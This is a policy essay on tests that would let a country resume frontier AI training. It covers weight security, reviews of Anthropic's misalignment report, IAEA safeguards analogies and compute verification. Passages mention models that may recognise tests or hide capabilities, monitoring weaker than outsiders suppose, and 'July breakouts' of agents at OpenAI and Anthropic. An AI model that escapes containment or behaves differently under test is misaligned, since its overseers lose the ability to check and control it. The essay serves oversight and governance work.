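To test a country's protection against theft, reviewers could use the five security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. Defending against a state takes the fourth or fifth level, and Belfield expects companies to need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach either. Since a qualified country would hold some of the most valuable files in the world, the fifth level seems the right requirement for the largest runs. Hired attackers should provide the evidence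 by trying to steal a decoy set of weights. A security certificate is much weaker evidence, because it may cover the office network and leave out the cluster where the training happens.

Testing should start before the training run. Belfield suggests that a developer submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plant operators must write. During the run, staff would test partly trained copies of the model at fixed intervals, against written thresholds that require them to stop. Reviewers would check whether staff had ever stopped a run because it crossed a threshold. If they never had, the thresholds may be too high, the tests may be too easy, or managers may routinely explain away the results. Many rules require tests only before release, which is too late. ARI notes that models used only inside a company have reached dangerous capability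 thresholds before public release.

The third part is outside review, in which people who don't work for the developer see the evidence and publish their opinion of it. Anthropic has gone further with this than most companies, and the results show how hard it would be to do across a whole country.

### Outside review at a willing company

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three ways the company's models might contribute to a catastrophe. One is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, and supported this with a chain of eight claims. Among other things, it considered its models unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. It also listed ways it might be wrong, including that models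 might recognise tests more often than it believed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

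This result makes it hard to use such a review as a pass mark. A country that qualified could train more capable models than it has now, and once it did, the argument that its models are too weak to do much damage would stop applying. A reviewer would need evidence that the safeguards could contain a stronger system, which is the part METR did not find convincing.

The terms of the review also matter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments, but readers still had to rely on the company to behave well.

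Access improved soon afterwards. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the material and report their reasoned conclusions. On 5 November METR published its first results under closer access, including its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

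In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Much of that evidence was ambiguous anyway, and researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain how to interpret it. So even after deep access, two well-informed and broadly friendly parties could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. An assessing body with members from rival governments would find it even harder.

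Some critics think METR was never the right body for the job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority there that the company couldn't take away. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges seems right about METR's lack of authority, but the point about closeness is less clear-cut. The October review was unflattering, and an earlier METR (2026) review found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR expected the company to revise the public version as a result. But a foreign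 government reading the reviews could not tell whether METR would have written them differently without the shared offices.

A country could remove part of the difficulty by passing a law that gives reviewers a right of access the company can't withdraw and lets the regulator choose the reviewers. ARI proposes that developers pay their examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, with a cap on the share of a reviewing firm's income that can come from any one developer. The supply of reviewers would remain a problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR examined the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so one organisation can cover several companies at once, at least for a month. But ARI thinks no healthy market of independent reviewers exists yet, and most countries that might apply would have no reviewers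 of their own.

### Verification access

The third test is whether outsiders can check for themselves. Reviewers would begin with a register listing every advanced chip in the country, its owner and its location. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring such a register, with a unique identity number for each chip. The reviewers could compare it with the manufacturers' sales records, then choose entries at random and inspect those chips. A small mismatch needn't mean the country fails, since chips break and companies go bankrupt. It would be more worrying if reviewers were told they couldn't see a chip because it belonged to a ministry.

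Law and practice are likely to differ most on entry to data centres. A law may promise access "subject to national security", or on thirty days' notice, which could give an operator time to finish a forbidden run and wipe the logs. The evidence should therefore include a short-notice trial visit to at least one site the government didn't suggest. Belfield also describes a way to check chips remotely, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips and treats a late answer as a sign that they may be busy with unreported work. The auditor learns nothing about the content of that work. Other detection methods have their own problems, and a country would pass this part by letting inspectors use them.

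Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the developer for months. A reviewer would want to know how early they learn of developments such as new training runs. If they first hear of a run from the press release, the company has given them little more than access to the office. A record of every request they made and how the company answered it, including refusals, would be useful evidence.

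An honest government might still fail this test because it has real secrets to protect. Trager and colleagues mention the belief that some states used the IAEA to acquire nuclear technology, and they expect similar attempts with AI. One way to protect those secrets is to have foreign inspectors confirm which chips were running and for how long, while domestic evaluators read the code and test the model. The foreign inspectors would then depend on the domestic regulator for the code and model checks, so the test scores shouldn't be averaged. Otherwise, a country with a perfect chip register and a captive regulator could pass on its average score, and nobody outside would know what its companies were training.

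### Where current law would leave an applicant

The table gives a rough judgement of the law as of December 2026. No legislature wrote its AI law with these tests in mind, so a fail is not a serious criticism.

| Test | European Union | California, New York, Illinois | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a training run | Unclear | Miss | Miss | Unclear |
| Licence before training | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
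| Incident reporting | Meet | Mostly meet | Miss | Unclear |
| Security of weights | Partly meet | Partly meet | Unclear | Unclear |
| Evaluations before and during training | Partly meet | Partly meet | Miss | Miss |
| Outside review | Partly meet | Illinois only, from 2028 | Voluntary | Government review only |
| Foreign access to chips and sites | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |

The European Union has the strongest law on paper. Its AI Act requires the developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine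 providers 3%...* (2026).

But these powers mostly concern models headed for European customers, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. After the July breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission asked both companies how they contained their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) mentions lawyers who think the exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach. If they are right, the Commission can take a model off the market but can't stop the training run that produces it, as a pause would require. On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, and those may settle the question. An EU application would also have to establish whether Brussels or the member states were applying, since the data centres are on national territory.

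American state laws rely on publication, incident reports and fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require one.

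ARI objects that these laws don't guarantee that the frameworks are any good. A developer in California has to publish how it protects its weights, but it chooses its own standard, so the state can check compliance but has little control over adequacy. Reviewers would also have a more basic problem, because the applicant would be the United States as a whole. California can't let foreign inspectors into a data centre in Texas, and it has no say over what the Pentagon trains.

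The federal government has no binding law of this kind. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

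Practice seems to have gone well beyond the order. ARI wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. So the United States has a firm practice with hardly any law behind it, the reverse of the usual problem. This practice is hard to credit because a reviewer couldn't say what the standard was, whether officials applied it equally to every company, or whether it would outlast the people running it. The last concern has a precedent, because Trump revoked an earlier executive order in January 2025. That order made developers report their largest training runs, and Belfield's account of American rules in 2024 relied on it. Conner also asks whether the new framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.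 If it does, American companies could not lawfully give the access that the third test requires.

Congress may yet change all this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years. A leaked Anthropic draft would also have displaced much state law, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing. A federal statute could greatly improve the United States' result on domestic oversight, but a weak one that overrode state laws would eliminate the incident reports and audits that reviewers could now cite. ARI proposes letting federal compliance replace a state rule only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well.

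China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023. A company whose public service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, and officials may ask it to explain its training data. The Measures do not apply to research and development that a company hasn't offered to the public, so they don't cover the training that a pause would restrict. Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law that would tie extra scrutiny to training compute. If it became law in that form, China would be closer to meeting the oversight test.

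On paper, then, China has no licence for training either, but few people doubt that Beijing could halt a training run with a phone call, and a drill would very likely go well. The power is listed as "unclear" in the table because it has no written basis in these rules, and because the same leadership decides both how hard to push AI and when to stop it. Independent review would be the hardest part for China, as Friedman's criticism of Plan A suggests, because the assessments go to the government and outsiders can't see how strict they are.

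No government in the table lets foreigners count its chips, which is unsurprising because no treaty requires it. None licenses training runs either, which is more awkward because a government could do that alone. Nearly all their AI laws take effect when a model is released to the public or after something has gone wrong. Belfield suggests building up gradually from existing rules. Companies would first notify the regulator of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment with the notice, and eventually need the regulator's approval, as they do for a rocket launch. A country that had taken the last step would have a record of approvals and refusals to show a reviewer.

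## How the IAEA reaches a conclusion about a whole country

Almost every government lets foreigners count its nuclear material, though none lets them count its AI chips. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications on the ground in 191 states and operated nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Each year the agency uses this work to reach a short finding about each state. The strongest finding, called the broader conclusion, is that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Because it covers places the government may not have declared, it is the closest existing equivalent to a qualification for a whole country.

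### What the ordinary agreement covers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a model text that governments negotiated in 1970 and 1971. Each state declares all the uranium and plutonium in its peaceful nuclear activities and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find in reactors, fuel plants and storage sites.

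Inspectors don't need to measure everything. Suppose a store holds 200 containers, and a government would have to empty ten of them to get enough material for a bomb. If it refills those ten with something harmless and inspectors open 41 containers at random, they have slightly more than a 90 percent chance of opening at least one fake. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives standard detection probabilities of 90, 50 and 20 percent, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. How often inspectors come depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. The standard intervals are one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel and a year for ordinary uranium.

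All this works only for material that inspectors know about. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared material kept passing inspection. Some of the hidden work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre where inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel. Laura Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer from 1985 to 2013, thinks the agency's habits were at fault, not its legal powers. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, she explains that the agency spent two decades judging each facility separately and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in a state. The drafters of the model text had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material the state reported.

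Between 1991 and 1993 the Board of Governors, the group of governments that oversees the IAEA, confirmed that inspectors must check whether a country's declaration is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out, as well as whether what it lists is correct. The question of completeness came up in South Africa, which had just accepted inspections, and in North Korea, whose first declaration didn't match what the agency found. Completeness is much harder to check than correctness, and probably would be for computer chips too.

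The ordinary agreement also lets a state take nuclear material out of inspection to fuel a military submarine, after agreeing arrangements with the IAEA. Australia is now discussing such arrangements, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Defence ministries would surely ask for a similar exemption from an AI pause, and a large one would make any finding about the whole country worthless.

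### What the Additional Protocol adds

At the end of 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, named for its planned length of two years. The Board approved the resulting model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state signs a protocol voluntarily, in addition to its ordinary inspection agreement. By the end of June 2025, 144 states had one in force and 47 states with inspection agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

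A state with a protocol must declare much more. *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013) lists every stage of the nuclear fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste, all the buildings on a nuclear site, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. The state must also report fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. A hidden programme needs scientists and machinery before it needs uranium, so these wider declarations give inspectors a chance to notice it earlier.

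Inspectors may then visit the declared places, and the protocol calls these visits complementary access. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours' notice is enough if they are already inspecting a site and want to see another building there. At Tuwaitha, a rule like this would have let them ask to see the buildings next door.

The protocol bars inspectors from using these visits to check declarations mechanically or systematically. In many places they need a specific question or inconsistency to justify a visit, and they must usually let the government explain it first. The government can also restrict access during the visit to protect commercial secrets or knowledge that would help others make weapons, as long as the inspectors can still settle their question. A government with valuable AI companies would want similar terms for its data centres.

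Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which looks for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The particles can show what kind of work went on in a room long after someone has cleaned it. The agency has its own laboratory near Vienna and uses a network of 26 others, including some in the United States, Russia and China, so most governments that doubt a result can find a laboratory they trust.

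The rest of the evidence comes from analysts in Vienna, who study trade data, scientific papers and satellite images. The agency bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025. An image might show a building missing from the state's map of a site, or a paper might describe experiments with material missing from the state's accounts. In either case the agency would ask the government to explain.

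### From a year's evidence to one sentence

For each state with an agreement, a state evaluation group of IAEA specialists reviews all this evidence. The group first works out how the state could get material for a bomb, without judging whether the government wants one. In one of the agency's examples, a state has a plant that processes uranium and a research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, secretly shape it into targets, irradiate the targets in the reactor and extract plutonium from them in a hidden workshop. Each step gives inspectors something to look for. The group also estimates how long the path would take. Inspectors check short paths, and those that use the most sensitive material, more often and more intensively.

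Each year the group draws up a plan of inspections, follows up any discrepancies and writes a report on the state. A division director approves the report, an internal committee reviews it and makes a recommendation, and the Director General reports the conclusions for all states to the Board. The Board's member governments take note of the conclusions together, without having to vote on each country, and authorise publication of the annual Safeguards Statement.

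To reach the broader conclusion, the agency must make two findings. The first is that it saw "no indication" that the state had diverted any of the material it declared, and the second is that it saw no sign of nuclear material or work the state had kept off its declaration. It then concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". If it can make only the first finding, it concludes that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

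The table gives the results for 2024, from the IAEA's summary of its Safeguards Statement for that year.

| States | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | "All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
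| Comprehensive agreement, no protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | 15 | Nothing |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The particular items under inspection remained in peaceful activities |
| The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under inspection at selected sites remained in peaceful activities, or the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allows |

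The Statement for 2025 changed little. The agency again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which the EU delivered to the Board in June. Ukraine again did not receive the broader conclusion because the war kept inspectors from some of its material, and the agency could not draw any conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities.

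The 15 states with no result had signed an old protocol, meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, that suspends most inspections and even the duty to send a first inventory. The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness, but nearly twenty years later some states still hadn't changed their protocols. Negotiators of a pause on AI training would be tempted to exempt countries with few chips in the same way. Such an exemption should expire automatically, because a country can import ten thousand chips much faster than it can build a nuclear industry.

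A finding of "no indication" is also not a guarantee. Rockwood quotes Hans Blix, who led the agency during the 1990s reforms, admitting that no system of inspections could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared activities. She thinks a search can still justify considerable confidence. In 2003 the IAEA reported that it had looked for signs of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and found none, and Iraq did not in fact have one.

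Confidence in the conclusion depends on how hard the agency looked, which is easier to state for declared material than for undeclared material and activities. In 2014 the IAEA expressed its goals at declared facilities as probabilities of detection within a set time, but described its goals for undeclared activities "in more general terms". Its newer procedure sets performance targets for undeclared steps too. Outsiders still cannot learn from a Safeguards Statement how likely inspectors were to have found a hidden plant. Governments deciding whether to let a rival resume frontier training would probably insist on knowing how likely inspectors were to detect hidden training.

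### How long states wait

The agency drew its first broader conclusion in 1999. Japan's protocol took effect at the end of that year, and the country has received the conclusion every year since 2004, as the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna told the Board in June 2026. Other countries have waited much longer. The United Arab Emirates' protocol took effect in December 2010. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that the country has now received the conclusion four years in a row, so its first was for 2022. Morocco's protocol dates from 2011, and its first broader conclusion was for 2024.

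The size of a country's nuclear industry doesn't explain these differences, since Japan's is one of the world's most complicated and Morocco has a research reactor. The quality of a state's declarations and the speed of its answers probably matter more. The agency sets no deadline for reaching a conclusion.

A state loses very little by waiting for the broader conclusion. It can build reactors, buy fuel and sell electricity in the meantime, under ordinary inspections. A state waiting for permission to resume frontier training couldn't train frontier models in the meantime, so a delay of twelve or thirteen years would amount to a refusal. The body assessing states would be under great pressure to finish sooner, and would have less time to notice inconsistencies.

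### South Korea's confession

South Korea received the conclusion less than four years after admitting to secret experiments. Its protocol came into force in February 2004. That August, after preparing the wider declaration the protocol required, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons need a high share. The scientists had made about 0.2 grams, enriched to an average of 10 percent and a maximum of 77 percent. The government said they had acted without its knowledge.

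Inspectors looked further and learned that scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s, and that the institute had produced some 150 kilograms of uranium metal without declaring it. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so the experimenters had less than a ten-thousandth of that. In November 2004 the Board called the failure to report these activities a matter of serious concern, but it noted that the experiments had not continued, and it did not send the case to the Security Council.

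The agency kept inspecting and asking questions. In its report for 2007, published in mid-2008, it drew the broader conclusion for South Korea for the first time. South Korea is on its 2014 list of states with lighter inspections.

The protocol probably prompted the confession, because it made the government ask its own laboratories what they had done. The outcome was sensible, because if admitting to a fifth of a gram of enriched uranium had permanently excluded the country, the next government to find something embarrassing in its files would have kept quiet. An AI review needs a similar allowance for a state that itself reports an old unauthorised training run. That allowance would be harder to grant, because a finished model keeps its abilities and a company could have copied the weights before the government found out, whereas half a gram of plutonium is no use to anyone.

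### Fewer inspections as a reward

States that have the broader conclusion can move to "integrated safeguards", the IAEA's name for a lighter combination of inspections under the ordinary agreement and the protocol. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor, whose spent fuel contains plutonium that no one can use until a chemical plant has extracted it. If the agency is satisfied that the state has no hidden extraction plant, a government that diverted the fuel would have to build one first, which would give inspectors more time to notice. Inspectors can therefore visit the reactor once a year instead of four times.

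The agency needs these savings. In the five years before 2014, the nuclear material it was responsible for grew by 14 percent and it took on 136 more facilities and other locations, but its funding did not keep pace. By 2014, 53 states were under integrated safeguards. In those states, the agency no longer had to cover every possible path to a bomb every year and could focus on the most important ones.

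A mistaken conclusion leaves the IAEA with fewer chances to correct it. The agency partly makes up for this with unannounced inspections, which by the end of 2013 it could carry out at 50 facilities in 23 states. A government that can't predict an inspection has to act as if one could come at any time.

Copying the IAEA's reward of reduced inspection into an AI agreement would be a mistake. A state that receives the IAEA's conclusion continues its existing nuclear activities, but a state that qualified for frontier training would start doing something more dangerous, so its large data centres would need more inspection than before. A fair reward might be less paperwork for small clusters and ordinary commercial computing.

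### The dispute over tailoring inspections to each state

The IAEA began designing a separate inspection plan for each state in 2001, and its report for 2004 called the underlying idea the state-level concept. The concept drew no serious opposition until 2012, when Russia attacked it at the agency's General Conference and other states joined in. Rockwood found this surprising because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement.

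The critics feared that officials in Vienna would make political or subjective judgements about governments. They wanted to know what counted as relevant information, and objected that the agency was extending the concept without approval from the Board or the General Conference. Some suspected it of asking states to accept measures their agreements didn't contain. The fear of unequal treatment is easy to understand. If inspectors visit one country more often than another with the same kind of agreement, its government will want a more specific reason than that the agency considered the country as a whole.

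The agency replied in 2013 with an eleven-page report. When that failed to satisfy the critics, it held six technical meetings and published a much longer document in 2014. It promised that the concept would add no new rights or obligations. It listed six factors that could change a state's inspection plan and said there were no others:

- the type of agreement and the conclusion already drawn
- the state's nuclear industry and technical ability
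- the competence of its national accounting system
- whether the agency can use certain methods there, such as unannounced visits
- how well the state cooperates
- the agency's past experience in the state

The IAEA added that these factors "are not used to rate or grade States" and exclude political considerations.

This addresses the complaint about hidden criteria better than the one about judgement. The number of reactors is easy to verify, but an official has to judge whether a ministry that took five months to answer a letter was uncooperative or understaffed. The finished plans are internal documents, so one government can't check how the agency treated another.

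Some critics also made a legal argument that would have done far more damage if accepted. They agreed that the IAEA could follow up signs of undeclared activity but denied that it had any right to look for them. Rockwood calls this disingenuous, since an agency that doesn't look is unlikely to find anything. Blix had answered the same argument in 1995 by comparing it to a man who searches for his key under a street lamp because the light is better there. Rockwood is defending a system she spent her career building, but the critics' argument would have put inspectors back where they were before they discovered Iraq's programme.

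The agency has since tried to leave less to individual judgement. Between 2019 and 2023 it revised its method for states that have the broader conclusion. Specialists from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia, the main critic, helped it define a model secret facility with standard processing times, so that two groups studying similar countries would get similar answers. By mid-2025 it had used the method for 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell. The IAEA says it can now "differentiate between States without discrimination", though this is its assessment of its own work. A body that assesses AI should also have shared standards, written with its critics' help, before its first review.

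### The Iran deal's early exit

In one case, the broader conclusion could have ended restrictions on a country early. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal but kept some restrictions, including limits on arms sales and ballistic missiles, for fixed periods of up to ten years, or until the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for Iran, if that came sooner. Paragraph 6, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, asks the agency's head to report to the Security Council as soon as the IAEA reaches that conclusion. The limits on enriching uranium had a separate timetable.

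*Broader Conclusion that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities*, a post on the blog Soldier of the Pen, argues that Iran must have asked for this clause, since the other parties had little use for it. If so, Iranian negotiators expected to bring a protocol into force and pass the evaluation. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021, and the IAEA never reached the broader conclusion for Iran.

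The clause is close to what a country-by-country restart would need, because a technical finding about one state would have lifted restrictions on that state without a new political agreement. It remains untested, and governments that cared about missiles and arms sales would also have pressed the inspectors to hurry or to wait, a kind of pressure that Morocco's evaluators never faced.

### The five states outside the procedure

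The IAEA has never drawn the broader conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). It can't do so under the present system, because the conclusion means that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and these countries have some in warheads.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, all five have signed voluntary agreements, with added protocols, that let the IAEA inspect material at selected sites. But they decide which sites are eligible, and they can withdraw material from inspection under the agreements' terms. The agency doesn't try to establish that any of these states has declared everything, although its experience in Iraq led it to check for this in other countries.

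For AI this is a serious gap, because the United States and China are the countries whose training runs matter most. The IAEA's experience of judging whole countries comes from states such as Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the UAE. That experience is useful because the first three make equipment or components that advanced chips depend on. It supports the idea that a middle-sized country will let outsiders look for undeclared activity on its territory and wait years for a conclusion, but it is very little evidence of whether the United States or China would.

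The two governments would be more likely to offer what they already offer the IAEA. In 2021 the United States asked the agency to consider monitoring plutonium on its way to permanent underground disposal, and the agency has since installed cameras and measuring equipment at the site that ships it. Either government could similarly invite AI inspectors to a handful of data centres of its own choosing. The inspectors could confirm what those data centres were used for, but any undeclared training would happen elsewhere.

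## Checking a country for undeclared AI training

To reach a conclusion about all of a country's computing, verifiers would need to find both that its declared data centres did only the work their operators reported and that nobody trained a model above the compute threshold anywhere else in the country. The IAEA's broader conclusion also requires two findings. Verifiers could be quite sure of the first and still know very little about the second.

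As of December 2026, inspectors could vouch for a declared data centre only if its chips had no power, or if they watched it constantly with wide access to its staff and code. They could also report finding no sign of an undeclared site drawing more than about 10 megawatts (MW), provided nobody had gone to great trouble to hide one. A smaller site could break the limit in MIRI's draft agreement within a month.

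### How quickly a data centre could break a limit

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose also that a training run gets 40 percent of that speed out of them, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. The site then delivers:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day

The site would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the ceiling in the hypothetical qualification described earlier. It would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

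The largest sites are now much bigger than this. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research group Epoch AI, projected that Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee, would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents (each the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip) in 2026, against 100,000 for the leading sites in mid-2024. On the assumptions above, Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two days. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a timetable of visits that suits today's biggest sites would be about three times too slow in a year.

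The IAEA bases the time between visits on how fast someone could commit a violation. Under the same rule, inspectors would have to visit the largest data centres every day or two, so in practice they would need to monitor them continuously.

### Checking that declared sites do the declared work

An inspector in a data centre can't tell by looking which machines are training a model and which are answering customers' questions, so verification starts with records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did. Verifiers check as much of the register as they can, and the operator then has to show that the unchecked chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

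How much verifiers must check depends on the compute limit. At 40 percent utilisation, the site with 100,000 chips delivers about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 8 percent of that, so verifiers who had accounted for 95 percent of the year's chip-hours could rule one out. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only 0.08 percent, so they would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of chip-hours. A high limit is therefore easier to enforce than a low one, but it also permits more dangerous models.

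*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) discusses three complementary approaches to checking claims like these: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Shih, Song and colleagues say the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that finding practical arrangements will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. Methods that other researchers have proposed fit these headings fairly well, and some of those researchers have judged how close each method is to use.

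Oversight by people with access to the sites is the most mature of the three. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", though it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to show whether any are removed. They also expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, because other inspection regimes have used them and an employee can expose almost any kind of false claim. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection as a mechanism, and cautions that companies' self-reports don't replace outside checks.

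Giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies is probably the quickest way to start checking the United States and China. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that this would be enough without futuristic technology, and Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often make up for missing tools. But the audits would have to work even if a government was trying to deceive the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grades audits on four levels, according to the assurance they give. It recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The fourth includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception, but the paper calls the highest levels "not yet technically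 and organizationally feasible". Even METR's study of a willing company, Anthropic, was published without most of its best evidence.

Proof-based methods aim to show a rival that a claim is true without revealing the secret information behind it. As Lawfare explains, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can verify that the right program ran on the right data but sees only the result. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, that modern cryptography can already do this for AI without revealing a model's weights or data.

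However, a proof about one computation doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check for other work. A device records the time and a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, for everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The operator keeps the data. If a verifier later asks about a particular hour, the operator must show that its declared workloads match the hashes for that hour. An operator that had secretly trained a model would have traffic it couldn't explain.

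Verifiers could also rerun samples of the declared work and compare the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" and which nobody has built.

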